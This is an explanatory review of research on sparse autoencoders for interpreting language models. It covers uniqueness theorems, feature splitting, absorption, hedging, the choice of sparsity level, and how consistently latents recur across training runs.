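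The theorem's guarantee requires a great deal of data. Ten features, two active at a time, form 45 pairs, and three random examples of each pair are enough, or 135 in all. In the Gemma example, with 160 of 73,728 latents active, the same rule gives about 10⁴⁹⁶ examples, but the dictionary is trained on 500 million. Fewer examples might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Later work relaxed some of the conditions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that small reconstruction errors lead only to proportionally small errors in the atoms. They also showed that the data need not contain every group of features. For example, if 100 features are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, the data need only contain the groups formed by the ten rows and ten columns, because each feature is the only one that its row and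 column share. If a researcher wrongly assumes 110 features, the dictionary still contains at least 90 of the true ones. Even for this grid, the proof uses more than 10¹⁴ examples of each group.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a similar result for sparse autoencoders. If a TopK autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly with exactly k latents, its features are unique up to order and scale, but real autoencoders are far from perfect reconstruction.

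### A theorem about rival dictionaries

These results compare dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues ask whether a smaller or sparser dictionary could describe the same network. They make four assumptions about a network with M features.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact linearity | f(x) = Az(x) for every input, with nothing left over |
| Sparsity | At most K features are active on any input, and no strength is negative |
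| Restricted isometry (lower half) | ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where γ is a fixed positive number |
| Richness | Every group of K features occurs together, in so many proportions that no finite set of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all |

Suppose another dictionary also satisfies the isometry condition and reproduces every activation exactly, with M′ atoms and at most K′ active at a time. The theorem then implies that K′ cannot be less than K. If the other dictionary has the same size and sparsity as the true one, it is the true dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer atoms, it must sometimes have at least 2K of them active at once.

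The proof starts with any K of the true features. Their combinations fill a K-dimensional space, and there are only finitely many groups of K′ rival atoms to cover it. Finitely many smaller subspaces cannot fill a space, so one group must cover all of it, which takes at least K atoms. If K′ equals K, every group of K true features spans the same space as some group of rival atoms. Comparing overlapping groups then isolates individual features, as in the grid.

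To rule out smaller rivals, Peng and colleagues link each true feature to the atoms that the rival combines to build it. They then use Hall's marriage theorem, which gives the conditions under which each member of one group can be paired with a different member of another. If K′ is less than 2K, each true feature can be paired with a different atom, so the rival must have at least as many atoms as there are true features.

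For almost any choice of feature directions, the penalty for a smaller dictionary can be much greater than doubling. They prove that K′ must be at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M,

provided that M and M′ are both larger than d. In a layer with 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% too few atoms would need more than 300 of them on some inputs.

The theorem doesn't rule out larger alternative dictionaries, because anyone can add superfluous atoms to a dictionary. It also doesn't prove that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the theorem's conclusion might be a reason to doubt its assumptions, since sparse autoencoders learn different features in different settings.

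Richness is also an idealisation. A model that limits the length of its input can receive only finitely many texts, so finitely many lines contain all their activations. A large enough finite number could replace the infinite one in the proof, but it would again be a number like 10⁴⁹⁶. Also, some features, such as "entirely in French" and "entirely in Japanese", can never occur together.

Uniqueness also depends on excluding random variation. One can apply an example from Squires and Ravikumar to a neuron that is on for half of all texts. The neuron might detect a concept that is present in half the texts and always switches it on, or one that is present in three-quarters of texts and switches it on in two-thirds of those texts. The neuron behaves the same way in both cases, but in the second case the concept is also present in half of the texts where the neuron is off. Peng and colleagues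 rule out the second explanation by assuming that the features determine the activation exactly.

### What an undersized dictionary should find

A real dictionary probably has far fewer atoms than the network has features, and it learns from one particular collection of text. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, the recovery principle, under which such a dictionary should still contain the features most common in its training data. The theorem requires the dictionary to use the true sparsity K and to have an average error within a fixed factor of the best possible for its size. It also requires that any two features appear separately often enough.

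They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and has room for very few words. The word "sidewalktree" would describe this scene efficiently. But to describe a tree alone, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. If "tree" is (1, 0) and "sidewalk" is (0, 1), then "sidewalktree" is (1, 1), "nosidewalk" is (0, −1), and their sum is (1, 0). This vocabulary also has two words, but it needs both to describe a lone tree and cannot describe a lone sidewalk. If the scenes vary enough, "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

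The theorem is much less useful for predicting how many features a dictionary should contain. When 32 features are active at once, the formulas in the proof require a feature to be more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ times as common as all the features left out of the dictionary combined. A dictionary could satisfy this only if it had room for practically every feature. The simulations are better evidence for the principle at realistic sizes.

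The recovery principle also excludes hierarchies, in which a narrow feature such as "jazz" never occurs without a broader one such as "music". A third theorem covers families of one broad feature and two narrower ones, where exactly one of the narrower features is active whenever the broad one is. If the family is common enough, a good dictionary has a separate latent for each of the three features, active on nearly the same inputs as that feature.

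This theorem doesn't determine the directions. If music has direction a and jazz adds direction b, a text about jazz might have the activation a + b. But this equals 1.5a + (b − 0.5a), so a dictionary with the atoms a and b − 0.5a works just as well. In both dictionaries, the same two latents are active on the text.

### Feature splitting

The main objection to the theory comes from feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. As a dictionary grows, several narrow latents often replace a broad one. If this continued indefinitely, there would be no reason to think that one dictionary size shows the network's real features better than any other. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Leask and colleagues that compared dictionaries of different sizes and found no canonical units.

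Not every latent splits, however. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared dictionaries of three sizes for astrophysics texts. Some latents split, while others reappeared at every size with cosine similarities above 0.98. Some apparent splits were new features. For example, a latent for luminous blue variables, a type of star, was present at all three sizes. In the largest dictionary, its neighbours included a latent for Lyman break galaxies that had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionaries.

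Peng and colleagues accept that splitting happens but argue that it is temporary. Suppose a network has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every text about a pet is about either a dog or a cat.

| Latents available for the family | Directions learned | Is one latent active for all pets? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Mostly pet, with a little dog and cat | Yes |
| Two | Pet plus dog; pet plus cat | No |
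| Three | Pet; dog; cat | Yes |

Some researchers call mixtures such as "pet plus dog" molecules. Shared components could explain why related latents often have similar directions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Words beginning with "a" followed this pattern in dictionaries for one of Google's embedding models. The table shows what share of the words with each two-letter beginning activated the best latent for "a".

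| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate latents had replaced the broad latent for most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". At the largest size, the broad latent was present again, alongside the narrow ones.

But the dictionaries also differed in sparsity. The two smaller ones used 32 latents per text and the largest used 128. When the smaller dictionaries also used 128, the dip and recovery disappeared. A tight limit on latents per text encourages mixtures such as "pet plus dog", just as sparsity favoured a combined latent for "Lily". Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit. If so, the broad latent's return is weak evidence that size alone reverses splitting.

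*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) raises a harder problem for this reply, because it describes splitting that a shortage of latents cannot explain. In sentences containing two names, autoencoders divided a binary attribute, the order of the names, among ten or more latents with no clear meaning, even though they could have used those latents for other attributes. A simple simulation produced the same effect. The data formed two round clouds, which two latents were enough to tell apart, but an autoencoder with many suitably chosen random latents had a lower loss.

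The meaningless latents also reappeared more often than expected by chance when the random seed or the training data changed. A latent can therefore recur without being one of the network's basic features, which affects how to interpret the tests of the atomic theory.

### Matching latents across sizes

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They collected about 90 million embeddings from each and trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents, doubling the size each time. They raised the sparsity level from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

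If dictionaries recover common features first, many features in a small dictionary should appear in every larger one. The researchers counted two latents as a possible match if the cosine between their atoms was at least 0.7. For each pair of dictionaries, they found the largest set of matches in which no latent appeared twice. They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary.

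| Dictionary size | Larger dictionaries compared | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The main result, that about 70% of features persist, is for dictionaries with 4,096 latents. The share is much lower for dictionaries with 32,768, even though their latents had to match in only two larger dictionaries. The number of persistent Gemini latents still rose with dictionary size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the theory predicts. For comparison, two Gemini dictionaries with 32,768 latents that differed only in their random seed matched on 54.5% of their latents.

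Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so these matches are not due to chance. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which allows quite different features to match. For example, "sidewalktree" has a cosine of 0.71 with "tree", so the mixture would count as a match for one of the features it combines.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that a cosine similarity of 1 can be misleading, because two latents can have the same direction and never be active on the same input. In their model of splitting, each narrow latent keeps the direction of the broad one but is active on only some of the broad one's inputs, so comparing directions would miss the split.

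Peng and colleagues repeated the test using the correlation between latents' strengths, again with a threshold of 0.7. At size 4,096, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents persisted. This is better evidence that the latents respond to the same texts. But a latent that has split could still pass, because a rare on-off latent has a correlation of about 0.7 with one that is active on exactly half of its texts and no others.

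Persistent latents also tended to be more common. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. This fits the recovery principle, but any method should learn common patterns more consistently, because the data contain more examples of them.

### Different training data and known hierarchies

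The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both collections. Peng and colleagues divided 12 datasets into those built from Wikipedia and the rest, and separately into two random groups. They trained a dictionary with 16,384 latents on each of the four groups and another on the full collection. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of dictionaries. Some pairs were trained on overlapping data, because the full collection includes all four groups.

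The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions, all at right angles to one another, along which the data vary most. At most 15% of these matched, and the median was 1%, so similar data do not make every method produce similar directions. But PCA is a weak baseline because its directions can rotate a great deal when the mixture of topics changes. A method that finds clusters of similar texts would better test whether the matches depend on atomic features.

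For the third prediction, that large dictionaries contain both broad and narrow features, the researchers used three hierarchies with known labels.

| Hierarchy | Levels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Beginnings of words | First letter, first two letters | 200,000 English words |
| Geography | Continent, country | 69,182 cities |
| Living things | Six levels, from kingdom to genus | 123,495 species |

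For each label, they used half of the data to choose the latent and threshold with the highest F1 score, then measured F1 on the other half. The average score at every level of every hierarchy was highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. If latents only became narrower as dictionaries grew, the scores for continents and kingdoms should have fallen.

Testing on separate data makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a larger dictionary contains more candidate latents, so one may fit a label well without being an atomic feature. For the geography result, the researchers embedded a question asking for each city's country or continent, because no dictionary reliably detected the continent without it. The geography latents may therefore reflect the answer to that question more than anything the model represents whenever a city is mentioned.

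### Other explanations for the matches

All three results could arise from structure in the texts. People write about jazz, potatoes and plant species in distinctive ways, so a method that detects recurring patterns may find these topics in almost any collection and any competent model. Peng and colleagues found that about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary, including those for trade tariffs and source-code comments, matched one in the largest Nemotron dictionary. They suggest that different models may share a set of atomic features. But both dictionaries were trained on the same texts, so the matches could equally reflect categories in the data.

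The predictions are also hard to falsify. The theorems give no realistic estimate of how many latents should match, so match rates of 26% and 73% both count as success. A more precise theory would have to predict these rates from the frequencies of the features.

Embedding models differ from chat models in ways that could favour the theory. Developers train them to give texts with related meanings similar vectors. The inner layers of a chat model represent individual tokens rather than whole texts, and they also carry information that later layers need to predict the next token. The embeddings came from the same 13 datasets that Nvidia had used to fine-tune its model. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on the residual stream next. Even if the theory holds for each layer separately, Garg and colleagues note that much remains to be understood about how layers work together.

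Finally, the recovery theorems assume a known K, the largest number of features active on any input, but nobody knows this number for a real model. In the researchers' simulations, dictionaries tolerated some error in k, the dictionary's setting for this number. On real embeddings, however, changing k to 128 in the 4,096-latent dictionary lowered the share of persistent latents from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron.

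## The case that extracted features depend on the method

Peng and colleagues found fewer persistent latents when they changed the sparsity level k. Sceptics think this kind of dependence on the method is unavoidable. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately with few active latents. The loss does not refer to the network's own features, so training will favour a wrong dictionary over the right one if the wrong one has a lower loss. More data and longer training would not help, because the problem is in the training objective.

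Researchers have shown several ways the extraction method can affect which features are found. They usually start with artificial data, where they know the true features, and then look for signs of the same effects in language models.

### Absorption

The earlier "Lily" example showed how a narrow latent can absorb a broad concept. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" adds (0, 1). A quarter of all tokens start with S, and a fifth of those are "short". Two dictionaries can each reconstruct every activation perfectly.

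| | Correct dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Latents active on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Average number of active latents per token | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of strengths per token | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The absorbing dictionary is sparser on both measures, and the encoder can easily produce it. If the "starts with S" latent has encoder weights (1, −1), its strength is 1 on other words beginning with S and 0 on "short".

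Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained an autoencoder with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, at the same frequencies as in the example, the autoencoder learned the absorbing solution. It had a latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents was not the cause.

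They then tested whether latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries track a word's first letter. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The atom of the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. However, the "short" latent's strength was about five times as great, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

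Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from that latent's atom, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model represents "short" as starting with S, and that the dictionary assigns this information to the wrong latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where the main latent fires only weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. But the first letters they tested may be unusually prone to absorption, since every word determines its own first letter, so the rates may differ for other concepts.

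Absorption matters most when missing a case has serious consequences. A latent that seems to detect deception could stay inactive on some kinds of deception, and someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would not see those failures.

### Hedging

If the dictionary has room for only one latent, the same data produce a different error. Suppose the latent's atom has length 1 and makes an angle θ with "starts with S", tilted towards "short". The best reconstruction along this atom has a squared error of sin²θ on other words beginning with S and 1 − sin 2θ on "short". The average error per token is

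0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ).

The error is 0.05 at θ = 0, where the latent represents "starts with S" exactly, and falls to a minimum of about 0.038 at θ = 13°. The atom is then (0.97, 0.23), so its "short" component is about a quarter the size of its "starts with S" component. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found about the same proportion in *Feature Hedging* when they trained a one-latent autoencoder on features with these frequencies.

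They call this mixing "hedging." Any correlation between features can cause it, whereas absorption requires one feature to imply another. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. A stronger ℓ1 penalty prevented hedging when the features had a weak positive correlation, but not when the correlation was negative or one feature implied the other.

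To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to each, and trained them on another 250 million. For comparison, they also continued training the original dictionaries without the extra latents. If the original latents contain pieces of features that had no latent of their own, they should lose those pieces when new latents are added.

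The old atoms changed more along the directions of the new latents than along random directions. This happened at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much larger at 4,096 or fewer. In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

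However, random directions are a weak baseline because the new atoms lie in the directions where activations vary most, and most changes to the old atoms probably do too. Some of the measured effect may therefore not be due to hedging.

Making a dictionary larger reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka training reduces absorption, but the smallest of its nested dictionaries is prone to hedging.

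Hedging adds some of "short" to the encoder weights for "starts with S", while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights of the nested losses so that the two errors would partly cancel. With one broad feature and three narrow ones, this gave an almost perfect dictionary.

For Gemma, the researchers used five nested sizes and gave the loss at each size about 0.75 times the weight of the loss at the next larger size. This did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka training on sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and a measure of splitting. The researchers could not explain why spurious correlation removal worked better with higher weights on the smaller sizes. They do not expect a single setting to correct both errors for every feature.

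### The wrong sparsity level

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if k, the number of latents it may use per text, is too low. Suppose "French" is (1, 0), "tennis" is (0, 1), and k is 1. The table compares the correct atoms with a dictionary that keeps the tennis atom but replaces the French atom with a mixture, (0.89, 0.45).

| Concepts present | Texts | Squared error per text, correct atoms | Squared error per text, mixed atom |
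|---|---|---|---|
| French only | 45 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Tennis only | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 30 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total error | | 30 | 15 |

The mixture halves the total error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) prove in *Sparse but Wrong* that when k is too low in cases like this, some small change towards mixed atoms always reduces the error. So training will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

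They confirmed this with five artificial features, two of which were active on average. With k set to 2, the autoencoder recovered all five. It ended with mixtures when k was 1.8, even though it started from the correct atoms. They suggest that a latent for French poetry in a real dictionary might contain a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together.

In a larger experiment, 11 of 50 features were active on average. When the dictionary could use only five latents per input, the correct atoms had a reconstruction error of 4.88 and the trained ones had 2.73. Researchers often compare autoencoders by this error at the same sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

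Setting k too high did less damage than setting it too low. With k at 18, many latents were still correct, while with k at 5 every latent was a mixture. Lowering k from 20 to 11 during training led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many errors.

One reply is to choose k more carefully. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose doing this with a measure that needs no labels, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Atoms that contain pieces of the same features point in similar directions, so the average should be lowest when atoms mix features least. In the artificial data, it was lowest when k matched the true sparsity level.

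For dictionaries with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the measure rose sharply when k fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, probes that used a few latents also performed best when k was around 200. Many public dictionaries have fewer than 100 active latents per token, which suggests that their features are more mixed than necessary.

This shows that some values of k are too low but doesn't establish a true value for either model. In one Gemma layer, the measure was almost flat over a wide range of k. In another layer, some latents seemed purer at k = 750 than at k = 200 while others seemed more mixed, so different latents may need different values. The best k also depends on the size of the dictionary. In the 50-feature data, a dictionary with only 25 latents worked best with k near 7.6, and hedging still affected its atoms.

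The best number of active latents may depend on the concept. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues found that latents for first letters were cleanest with 25–50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. They warn against treating these as optimal values, because the results varied by letter.

### Latents that come apart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They tested completeness with eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

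Researchers added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Latents unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so they carried new information. Latents with a close counterpart tended to increase it, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. In a comparison of the two smallest dictionaries, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents, including one that responded to "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

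The theory of atomic features easily explains missing latents, since it predicts that a small dictionary will find only the most common features. Latents that combine several concepts are harder to explain. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, three for colours and three for shapes, uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it uses only one at a time. Optimising for sparsity therefore favours the larger dictionary, even if colour and shape are independent and the network represents them separately.

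To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 latents, with about four active on each atom, and explained 55% of the variance in the atoms. It broke down the atom for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E.

The researchers then gave a language model the descriptions of an atom's parts and asked it to choose the atom's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the 3,072 latents of a dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

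These results show that many latents in large dictionaries share components, but they don't show that the network has no basic features. The four wrong answers in the test came from random latents, so a rough topic match would often have been enough to pick the right one. The 45% of variance that the parts did not explain may include whatever is specific to Einstein. In that case, the atom could be a real "Einstein" feature plus broader features it had absorbed.

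Sparsity may also explain some of the results. The GPT-2 dictionaries averaged only 35–44 active latents at every size. If that is too few, it would encourage latents that mix several features, and a dictionary with more active latents might have fewer of these mixtures. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Features that are not single directions

All the cases so far assume that each true feature has a single direction, which is not true of the circle of weekdays. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) reports that circles for days of the week and months of the year have a causal role in language models' computations.

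A sparse autoencoder cannot represent a circle with a single latent. If it can use only one latent at a time, it has to place atoms around the circle and represent each point by the nearest one. For a circle of radius 1, the largest squared error depends on the number of atoms.

| Atoms around the circle | Largest squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.01 |

A larger dictionary can keep reducing the error by dividing the circle into smaller pieces, and no number of pieces is the natural one. If the dictionary can use two latents at once, three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can represent every point exactly, whatever angle the set is rotated by. The number and directions of the atoms therefore depend on the settings and on chance.

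Real weekdays are less arbitrary, because there are seven of them and a dictionary could have one latent for each. But seven separate latents would not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, as the circle does.

Nelson and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as covering curved surfaces with flat patches. They prove that different training runs can learn nearly the same patches under conditions such as low reconstruction error and enough varied data. But a patch that appears in every run may be only a piece of a larger feature.

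Dictionaries can still help researchers find these shapes. Leask and colleagues note that when researchers reconstruct GPT-2's activations for weekdays from a cluster of latents, the reconstructions form a circle. But someone has to recognise that the latents belong together.

A dictionary could also treat several atoms as one unit, so that a circle has its own two-dimensional block. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a related technique, the group lasso, which selects or discards variables in groups, might remedy absorption, but they left testing it to future work. The researcher would also have to choose the groups or their sizes, and the features could depend on that choice too.

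### What dictionaries leave unexplained

The two Gemma dictionaries described earlier left about a fifth of the variance unexplained. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues used, the error fell slowly as size increased. A 128-fold increase, from 768 to 98,304 latents, reduced the error from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling reduced it by 18% and the last by only 6%.

Part of this error could come from rare features that a larger dictionary would include. But Engels found that dictionaries of different sizes and sparsity levels reconstruct largely the same tokens badly. A significant part of the error is linearly predictable, so it is not just noise. He suggests that the error may contain features that are active on a large share of inputs. A method that allows only a few active latents is poorly suited to such features, and they would violate the sparsity assumption behind the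 uniqueness theorems.

Adapting the network to the dictionary can reduce the effect of these errors. Engels kept the dictionary fixed and trained the surrounding parts of the language model to compensate for the imperfect reconstructions. This removed 30–55% of the extra prediction error that the dictionary had caused, but the dictionary then described a slightly different model.

### Features for a purpose

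On one view, the phrase "the features of a network" has no definite meaning until someone states a purpose. A researcher who wants to detect every word beginning with S needs a broad latent, while one studying how the model uses "short" may prefer a narrow one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* compares sparse autoencoders with a reference dictionary built from labels. The model's task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The labels give the two names and their order. The dictionary's entry for each label is the average activation on sentences with that label, minus the overall average. The researchers then tested how well they could change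 the names and their order using the reference dictionary and using sparse autoencoders.

Some autoencoders trained on sentences from the task worked about as well as the reference dictionary, so they were useful for that task whether or not their latents were the model's true features.

A single dictionary may serve several purposes. Karvonen and colleagues first concluded that the best autoencoder depends on the task. After adding Matryoshka autoencoders to their benchmark, they suggested that a large one with 50–150 active latents might perform well on many tasks.

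The best argument against the purpose-based view is that the network itself makes some descriptions better than others. In the task with Mary and John, not every set of labels described the activations well. The researchers chose labels that earlier experiments had shown to matter in the model's computation, and the alternatives they tried were no better. One alternative was in principle more expressive but ended up approximating the same features.

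The evidence for absorption also supports this argument. A "starts with S" latent that is inactive on "short" is wrong only if the model represents "short" as starting with S. The ablation experiment showed that it does, and this would be true whatever the researcher's purpose. Such experiments can establish individual facts about what a network represents, but they don't show that those facts add up to one complete list of features.

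## Do dictionaries find the true features, and the same ones in each run?

If a network has one set of features and dictionary training recovers it, two training runs that start from different random values should give the same dictionary. Researchers can test this on any model because they don't need to know the true features. A stricter test uses artificial data, where researchers create the features themselves and check whether the dictionary contains them.

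### Comparing two dictionaries

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so to compare two runs, a researcher first has to pair up their latents. Researchers usually do this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose each run gives three latents in three dimensions. The table shows the cosine between each pair.

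| Atoms in run 1 | Run 2: (0.8, 0.6, 0) | Run 2: (0.6, −0.8, 0) | Run 2: (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | −0.28 | 0.64 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The first two atoms of run 1 are both closest to the same atom of run 2, but a one-to-one pairing can match only one of them to it. The best pairing matches it to the second atom, giving cosines of 0.60, 0.96 and 0.60, with an average of 0.72. If each atom were matched to its nearest neighbour, the average would be 0.79. Some researchers report the average and others report the share of pairs above a threshold, often 0.7. With that threshold, one-to-one pairing finds one shared atom out of three and nearest-neighbour matching finds two.

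These measures assess the consistency of atoms. Coefficients are consistent to the degree that paired latents have the same strengths on the same inputs. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measures this by correlating the strengths of paired latents across many inputs. Nelson and colleagues count the latents that are active on an input in both runs and divide by the number active in at least one run. If latents 1, 2 and 3 are active in one run and the partners of 1, 2 and 4 are active in the other, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

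### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They then paired the latents twice, once by their atoms and once by their encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42% of latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

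Training more autoencoders helped only a little. With nine of them, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1 on the detection test. The latent paired with it in another run responded to characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. A single dictionary therefore leaves out many latents that people could interpret.

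The overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Similarities between Gemma Scope dictionaries for neighbouring layers may therefore come partly from their shared starting values.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, and the atoms of TopK autoencoders had an average cosine of 0.80 after one-to-one pairing. (They call this average a "mean correlation coefficient", or MCC. Choi and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the consistency of coefficients.)

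The two results are less contradictory than they look, because an average cosine of 0.80 can coexist with many unmatched latents. For example, if 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45, the average would be 0.80. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match, and their dictionary was twice as large. Song and colleagues tried many training settings and reported the ones with the highest consistency. Neither study separates these effects, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the difference between the results.

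Common latents were much more consistent than rare ones. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the average cosine was 0.51 for latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. Pairs with similar atoms also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired latents' automatic descriptions from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with cosines below about 0.11.

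The largest study of this kind is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent in one dictionary had a counterpart in the others with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table also includes other types of autoencoder with the same number of latents.

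| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

ReLU autoencoders were the most consistent, but they reconstructed activations less well than TopK autoencoders with about as many active latents. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more consistent than TopK, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. In Song and colleagues' study, a larger share of the ReLU latents were very rarely active, which lowered their average consistency. The ranking of autoencoder types therefore seems to depend on how researchers train them.

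More training data did not eliminate the unstable latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased it from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

### What the unstable latents contain

An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of several ways to describe something the network really represents. Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence for each. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. The researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions.

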